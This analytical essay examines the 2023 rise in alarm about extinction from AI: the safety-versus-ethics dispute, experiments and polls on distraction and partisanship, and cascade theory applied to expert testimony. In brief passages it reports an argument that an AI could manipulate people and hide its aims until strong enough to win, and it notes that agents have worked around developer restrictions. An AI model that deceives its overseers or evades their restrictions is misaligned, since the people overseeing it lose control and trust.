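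Those who put present harms first thought the warnings did damage. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker called them a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from what regulators needed to fix. *Nature*'s editors wrote that month that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in October that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

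The camp's fullest argument was *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published in the magazine Noema in July 2023. They observed that one species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They thought AI could do none of these by itself while people supplied its chips and electricity. They argued that a fully automated economy would have to come in stages, each a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and step in. They also compared the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. If a disaster counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs every other problem. They accepted that some research on the risk of extinction from AI was worthwhile, but did not want that risk ranked with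 pandemics and nuclear war.

Häggström complains that AI ethicists rarely explain why the arguments for extinction risk fail. Richards and colleagues did explain, and they disagree with him mainly about whether warning signs would be visible in time. Häggström argues that an AI without robots could persuade people to act for it, and might hide its aims until it was strong enough to win. In that case the checkpoints would pass without anyone noticing a problem. Richards and colleagues had considered persuasion, and recommended teaching people to resist manipulation by existing AI systems.

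A third camp opposed slowing AI at all, and Häggström thinks the quarrel between safety and ethics makes little sense without it. Andrew Ng had rejected the pause on the day the letter became news. Marc Andreessen argued in his Techno-Optimist Manifesto of October 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths that the technology could have prevented. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November against letting speculative predictions distract from more immediate problems. Whittaker and Buolamwini made the same argument, but they wanted tighter control of companies such as Meta, which wanted to keep building AI.

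The camps overlapped. Many people who signed the pause letter were more worried about misinformation or careless engineering than about extinction, and one of the Noema article's four authors was a vice president at Google.

### Did talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Richards and colleagues explained how the distraction they feared could happen. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people "take cues from each other about what to attend to". That amounts to a cascade in attention, which could happen even if nobody's beliefs changed. They also thought some remedies would conflict. Limits on publishing AI models might keep a dangerous one out of reach, but could also make it harder to expose what companies were doing or to prevent monopolies.

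Häggström points out that alarm about extinction could instead increase the attention paid to present harms. Suppose a committee spends 100 hours a year on AI, 60 of them on present harms and 40 on extinction. If extinction rises to 60 hours and the total stays the same, present harms lose 20 hours. But if the alarm makes the committee double its total to 200 hours and extinction takes 120, present harms get 80, a gain of 20. Such a gain would fit Kasperson and colleagues' suggestion that Three Mile Island might have made people more worried about chemical factories too.

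An analysis that Häggström cites as preliminary used Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in present harms. Its author, who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the safety camp, assumed that general interest in AI affects both, and that all other influences on them are independent of one another. Under those assumptions, interest in existential risk had no detectable effect on searches for ten of the 14 topics and people tested. A rise of one standard deviation in that interest was estimated to reduce searches for copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for AI ethics by 0.1. It was estimated to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3 and searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the warnings, by 0.4.

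The assumption of independence is doubtful, as the author conceded. A Senate hearing could prompt people to look up both extinction and bias on the same day, and the method would then wrongly attribute the interest in bias to the interest in extinction. Enough events like that would hide a real tendency for extinction to draw attention away from bias. The raw figures are still reassuring for the ethics camp, because searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright were all higher after the spring of 2023 than before it.

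The evidence from funding and policy is mixed. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant, though the foundation may have planned the grant long before the surge. Buolamwini herself called President Biden's executive order "quite comprehensive". At Bletchley, however, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects linked to catastrophe. Only one covered democracy, rights and fairness, which the British organisers said other national and international bodies were already addressing.

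The best evidence about public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would not differ between groups. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were and how much each would matter, and those in the third gave all three ratings.

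The table gives the effect of reading about existential risks. The figure in brackets is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (0.00) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
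| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms was a lower rating of those harms' impact in the second study, and this did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Häggström cites an earlier experiment in which people who had read about AI safety became more willing to support action on present harms.

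The experiments are good evidence that extinction warnings do not make the public care less about bias or lost jobs, but weak evidence about how officials spend their time. Survey respondents can worry about every risk at once, while legislatures and foundations have to choose among them. Participants had also lived through a year of such warnings before they saw the headlines in the experiments.

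The accusation of distraction has persisted despite this research. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords said that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, called the extinction thesis an "ideological distraction" from the growing power of a few companies. He listed misallocated resources among its observable consequences, but did not measure how much attention or money had shifted.

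### From shared worry to a party gap

In July 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's pollsters that AI could eventually threaten the human race. In a poll of 1,001 voters, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. An AI Impacts review of American polls found that Democrats and Republicans supported regulation to a similar degree. In Congress, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had written a bill together, and the Policy Institute's list of members with proposals on AI included people from both parties.

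Republicans had been more uneasy than Democrats about AI in daily life. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported from Pew's surveys that this difference had gone by June 2025. In 2026 the result depended heavily on the question. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked about AI's risks to society, while YouGov asked about the end of humanity and how serious AI's risks were. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute.

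| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the human race | 75% | 78% | Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute |
| 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% | Anderson and Bishop |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | YouGov |
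| July 2026 (published) | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | Labow |

The Wisconsin result and YouGov's September result are compatible because the Wisconsin figure includes everyone who saw AI as somewhat, mostly or very risky, while YouGov's figures include only those who answered "very serious". Nearly everyone in both parties sees some risk, but Democrats are much more likely to call it very serious. The September poll also came after a month of new warnings, which could have widened the gap between the parties.

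The comparison of concern about extinction that covers the longest period is by ideology, which overlaps with party but is not the same. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' concern barely changed.

President Trump's position could help explain why conservatives' opinions did not change. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that he opposed slowing AI because China might gain an advantage, even as leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. His supporters seem to share his concern about competition. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center (2026) that it was very or extremely important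 for the United States to lead in AI.

Liberals may have been reacting to who was in charge. According to The Washington Times (2026), the two parties viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024, but two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. In March 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The figures for trust in the European Union were almost exactly reversed. Someone who thinks the government will let companies do as they like has a reason to expect more harm from AI, even if her opinion of the technology hasn't changed. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, under President Biden.

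AI has not yet become one party's issue. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill together, which would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to federal testing. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of respondents named the Democrats, 21% named the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. A New York Times/Siena poll that month gave Republicans a small lead (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

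The chances of disagreement show how far the public still is from two solid camps.

| | Two people from the same group disagree | People from different groups disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Single cascade (90% alarmed in both groups) | 18% | 18% |
| Local cascades (90% and 10% alarmed) | 18% | 82% |
| Liberals and conservatives, 2023 | 49% | 49% |
| Liberals and conservatives, 2026 | 48% of liberal pairs, 49% of conservative pairs | 51% |

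These figures count everyone who did not report concern as unconcerned and don't measure how strongly people feel. Even so, two randomly chosen liberals in 2026 were almost as likely to disagree about extinction as a liberal and a conservative.

### One cascade, several, or an old disagreement

A single cascade could explain why the parties held similar views in 2023, but so could a common shock or films that supporters of both had seen. The public agrees on caution. In September 2026, 30% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Speeding up AI has little support outside the industry, and only 8% of voters favored it in July 2023. On extinction, though, both ideological groups remained almost evenly split, and the later rise among liberals alone does not look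 like the effect of a single cascade on everyone.

The critics' experience is also evidence against a single cascade. Critics kept speaking out, and at least three of them, including Whittaker and Bender, abruptly gained Twitter followers around the time of the spring warnings.

Local cascades are more plausible among specialists. Häggström observes that the closer forecasters are to San Francisco and Silicon Valley, the sooner they expect AI to transform the world. People there could be copying one another, or they could be seeing systems that the companies have not released. The pattern is consistent with either explanation. Among voters, a local cascade should have reduced disagreement within each group, but that disagreement has hardly fallen so far. The 19-point rise among liberals could be the start of a local cascade, in which case later polls should find liberals increasingly agreeing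 with one another.

The evidence suggests that experts already disagreed and that the surge made their disagreement louder. Hoes and Gilardi trace the worry about misdirected fears back to a 2016 article in Nature. In November 2022, a couple of weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in a lecture that the ethics and safety communities "despise each other". Complaints that extinction risk was a distraction multiplied after the two open letters of 2023. Two years later, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* still set out to explain a "massive divergence" among experts. That divergence is hard to reconcile with a cascade that had swept up the profession.

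The gap between liberal and conservative voters is new, so an old disagreement cannot explain it. It fits best with the group pathway of Kasperson and colleagues, in which people begin to interpret a risk through a political conflict they already care about. A change of government would test this. If liberals became more alarmed mainly because they distrust the people now in charge of AI policy, their concern should fall under a president they trust, and conservatives' concern should rise. If liberals were responding to the AI systems themselves, their concern should change little under a new president.

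## Can a belief spread by a cascade still be justified?

People can copy a true belief as easily as a false one, so showing that alarm about AI spread by imitation would not show that the alarm was mistaken. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether AI could cause human extinction, whether a particular person was reasonable to believe that it could, given what she knew at the time, and whether the agreement of many people gave anyone else more evidence for that belief.

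In early 1979, new studies reported very high rates of miscarriage and other illness near the buried waste at Love Canal, and the press treated them as sound science. Within two years the studies had lost all credibility, according to Kuran and Sunstein, and later research by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among residents. A resident in the summer of 1979 may well have been wrong about the danger but reasonable to believe in it. Her neighbours' agreement, however, gave her very little extra evidence, because they had read the same reports.

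### The genetic fallacy and its limit

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is no evidence about a molecule, but chemists later found good evidence for the ring, so the origin of the idea no longer matters. Similarly, someone who first feared AI because of a film and later studied the arguments may have good grounds for the fear.

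A belief's origin does matter when it is the belief's only support. Suppose a reader knows nothing about AI except that ten experts, each right 70% of the time, have endorsed the warning one after another. If she starts at 50% and thinks they judged independently, her estimate should rise to 99.98%. If she then learns that each expert saw the earlier endorsements and that a cascade began after the second, she should disregard the other eight and lower her estimate to 75%, as in the earlier worked example.

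Her estimate should stay above 50%, because the first two endorsements still carry some evidence and she has learned nothing that suggests AI is safe. Evidence of copying removes support for a belief without supporting the opposite belief. It also makes no difference to people who had other grounds for concern, as Hinton and Bengio said they had.

### Why joining a cascade can be reasonable

Kuran and Sunstein wrote that there is "nothing irrational about participating in an informational cascade", although critics often use their theory of availability cascades to dismiss public scares. People who know little about a risk can benefit from following others who may know more. Kuran and Sunstein defended the availability heuristic on similar grounds, since someone with little time may do best to judge a risk by the incidents that come to mind.

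They also thought it reasonable to care about one's reputation, and called indifference to it "a mark of sociopathy". But concern for reputation can give people a reason to say something they have no reason to believe. Everyone in a reputational cascade can therefore be acting sensibly, even though their statements provide no evidence that the belief is true.

Kuran and Sunstein credited availability campaigns with overcoming "public torpor" and starting debates on neglected problems. Their examples of availability cascades include both the struggle for black civil rights and McCarthyism. Calling the 2023 campaign an availability cascade leaves open which of the two it more closely resembled.

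Copying other people's choices can be reasonable for each person and still serve the group badly. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused. Those refusals give each patient some reason to suspect a fault, so a few early refusals can lead many people to turn down a healthy kidney. Anyone who follows the crowd also withholds her own evidence from the people behind her, and economists call the resulting harm an information externality.

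### Sunstein and Slovic on whose judgment should count

People who rely on others' judgment have to decide whose judgment to trust. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency compared its experts' views of environmental dangers with the public's. The public's greatest worries included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts considered a high concern. The experts rated indoor radon a high concern, but the public ranked it near the bottom. In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Paul Slovic's collected papers, Sunstein (2001) argued that governments should generally follow the experts in such cases.

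Sunstein took much of his evidence from Slovic. In one study, people estimated how many Americans died each year from 40 causes. They overestimated deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and murder, and underestimated deaths from less newsworthy ones, such as asthma and diabetes. In another, many people agreed that no exposure to a cancer-causing agent is safe, but most toxicologists disagreed. Sunstein concluded that what usually matters is "actual risk, not perceived risk".

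Slovic accepted that people misjudge the number of deaths, but thought they also consider things that the number leaves out. Besides the qualities that the amplification framework stresses, such as control and familiarity, they care whether a risk is unfairly distributed and whether it threatens future generations. He called this a "rival rationality" that experts should respect. In *Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science* (1999), he argued that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed", and that values influence scientists too, particularly "when they are working at the limits of their expertise".

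In 2005, Sunstein proposed that politically independent experts should make such decisions by comparing costs and benefits. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, objected that the fears he called irrational often express people's ideas of a good society, and that a cost-benefit calculation would discard those values along with the factual errors. They conceded that discarding the values might spare the law a divisive fight over whose should win. Replying to Sunstein again in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) argued that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids dismissing public fears as mere failures of reasoning.

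Sunstein's approach is hard to apply to extinction from AI because it requires a reliable estimate of the risk. The AI researchers' median estimate was 5%, but they disagreed widely, and a forecast of human extinction is surely at the limits of anyone's expertise. Sunstein also acknowledged that experts are vulnerable to cascades, and that toxicologists in industry were more optimistic about chemicals than those in universities or government.

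Slovic's approach can justify worrying more about a 5% chance of extinction than about the same expected number of road deaths, because extinction would be irreversible and would affect all future generations, and how much a danger matters is partly a question of values. But the approach cannot justify raising the estimate from 5% to 50%, because the likelihood of extinction depends on the facts.

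### How much evidence 300 signatures contain

The case for deferring to experts is that their judgments usually reflect evidence that other people don't have or couldn't interpret, so a non-specialist who ignores those judgments is ignoring the best information available to her.

Three hundred experts may not be 300 times as informative as one, because experts who share papers, teachers and AI models can also share mistakes. Davis-Stober (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, points out that when people see one another's predictions, the predictions become more alike and the group can become less accurate. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

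A short formula gives the smaller number. Suppose that n experts estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have variance v, and that any two experts' errors have correlation r. If someone averages the estimates, the variance of the average's error is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m independent experts, it would be v / m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives the same expression for experts who give probabilities. For 300 signatories with a correlation of 0.2, it gives 300 / (1 + 299 × 0.2) = 300 / 60.8 = 4.9, so they carry about as much information as five independent signatories.

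| Number of signatories | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 300 | 18.8 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

However many people sign, their combined opinion is worth no more than that of 1/r independent experts, where r is the correlation between their errors. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains that adding experts averages out their individual errors but leaves the error they share unchanged. One equally accurate expert whose errors were independent of the group's would add more information than the last 280 of the 300 signatories combined.

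Ignoring correlation between experts does more harm as the group grows. Kahn simulated groups of up to ten experts and combined their forecasts in several ways. Treating the experts as independent worked well when they were, but the combined forecasts became much worse as the correlation and the number of experts increased.

The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. Kahn's version also assumes that the logarithms of their forecast odds follow a bell curve. But real experts often form clusters. If the 300 signatories came from two camps of 150, with a correlation of 0.2 within each camp and none between them, they would be worth about ten independent experts instead of five.

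The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for the people who signed in 2023. To measure it, researchers would have to compare the signatories' forecasts with the outcomes of many similar questions, and no such set of outcomes exists for human extinction. They also cannot infer the correlation from agreement alone, since experts who are all correct will also agree.

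Even five independent experts can provide strong evidence. If each is right 70% of the time and all five are alarmed, a reader who started at 50% should raise the probability that the alarm is warranted to 98.6%. But this calculation assumes that the reader sees every expert's judgment, and an open letter doesn't show who refused to sign. Suppose the organisers had approached 20 such experts, and 15 had refused because they found the evidence reassuring. A reader who knew this should put the probability at about 0.02%.

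### Do people notice copied testimony?

*Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2025) reports three experiments on how people judge agreement that may result from copying. Earlier studies had suggested that people hardly take copying into account. In those studies, characters each drew a coloured ball from an urn and guessed which colour was more common inside. Participants trusted a unanimous group as much when its members had heard one another's guesses as when they had guessed privately.

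Richardson and colleagues used a story with more social detail, in which five teammates choose between a yellow and a blue model aeroplane by voting aloud, one after another. In the first experiment, 238 participants learned that the first speaker privately preferred yellow and the other four preferred blue. When the story described the first speaker as "very popular", 88 of 118 participants expected at least one teammate to switch to yellow in public, compared with 46 of 120 when it did not mention popularity. Most participants thought the teammates would still privately prefer blue, and they tended to trust those private opinions over the public votes.

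In the second experiment, 246 people saw only the public votes, all five for yellow, and rated which plane was better on a 20-point scale. Their average rating was 3.7 points on the yellow side of the midpoint when the story did not mention popularity, but only 2.4 when the first speaker was popular. Suspicion thus reduced their trust in the unanimous vote by about a third. In the third experiment, the dissenter spoke last, and the dissenter's popularity did not affect how much participants trusted the team's decision.

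Richardson and colleagues suggest that people mainly look for social motives behind what others say, and rarely suspect that a speaker has sincerely deferred to earlier ones. If so, newspaper readers in 2023 would have discounted signatories who seemed to want approval or publicity, but not those who had honestly relied on one another. Many critics also concentrated on motives, although sincere people who trust the same mistaken source will make the same mistake.

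These experiments are only indirect evidence about 2023, because the participants judged fictional teammates rather than real scientists. Richardson and colleagues also caution that their results can't be compared directly with the urn studies, which differed in several ways. They note that influence sometimes makes a group more reliable. If only the first few speakers know the subject, the others should follow them. A reader who ignored every opinion that others might have influenced would have almost nobody left to learn from.

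### A reader, a researcher and a minister in June 2023

An ordinary newspaper reader in June 2023 could see that eminent scientists disagreed about extinction, but she had no quick way to check who was right. Suppose she at first put the probability of extinction at 1%. She treats the extinction statement's signatories as five independent experts, and thinks each was twice as likely to sign if the danger was real as if it was not. Her odds rise from 1:99 to 32:99, or about 24%. If she then gives the same weight to three independent critics, her odds fall to 4:99, or about 4%.

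Both estimates are reasonable given how little she knew about the experts' independence, and either would justify taking the warning seriously. She would not have been justified in being certain, or in raising her estimate every time a newspaper repeated the same names.

A machine-learning researcher had less excuse for deferring. She could try GPT-4 and judge the technical arguments herself. Other people would also treat her signature as an expert's opinion, so if she signed only because Hinton had, they would in effect count his evidence twice.

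She could have avoided this by publishing her own estimate separately from the one she reached after listening to colleagues. For example, if her own study of the evidence suggested 4% and her colleagues' average was 16%, she might give the two equal weight and act on 10%. Publishing both the 4% and the 10% would let others use her evidence without counting her colleagues' evidence again. She could also reasonably sign to make the subject easier to discuss, if she said that was her reason.

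A minister could judge which measures would be worthwhile across the range of reasonable estimates without settling whether AI would cause extinction. Testing the most capable models might be worthwhile whether the probability was 1% or 20%, while an indefinite ban might be worthwhile only at 20%.

A minister, unlike the reader, could also pay for new evidence. A government team that ran its own tests on AI models might avoid some of the signatories' mistakes, so a minister who suspected a cascade had an additional reason to set up such a team. It would have been unreasonable to treat the number of signatories as proof of the danger.

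### What later events can show

By late 2026, AI systems were far more capable than GPT-4, and some AI agents had worked around restrictions their developers had set. These incidents are some evidence that the 2023 belief was true, because agents are more likely to evade restrictions if people could lose control of AI than if they could not. However, evading a restriction is a long way from causing extinction.

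Humanity's survival since 2023 is very weak evidence against the danger. Suppose someone in June 2023 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 10%, spread evenly over the period. Survival until the end of 2026 should have lowered her estimate only to about 9.6%.

Neither development can settle whether the shift in opinion was justified in 2023, because nobody had this evidence then. Someone who bets her savings on one number at roulette and wins has still made a foolish bet. Likewise, a reader who became certain of the danger by counting signatures reasoned badly, even if she turns out to be right. Conversely, the Love Canal resident of 1979 was no less reasonable for having trusted studies that were later discredited.

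If any specific predictions that signatories of the extinction statement made in 2023 came true more often than their critics' predictions, this would be indirect evidence that the signatories were reliable. The statement itself contains no prediction with a date or a measurable outcome, so researchers would have to find such predictions in the signatories' other writing. Even an excellent record would show only that trusting them worked out well. Whether a reader was justified in trusting them in June 2023 depends on the reasons she had at the time, such as their scientific achievements and the quality of their arguments.
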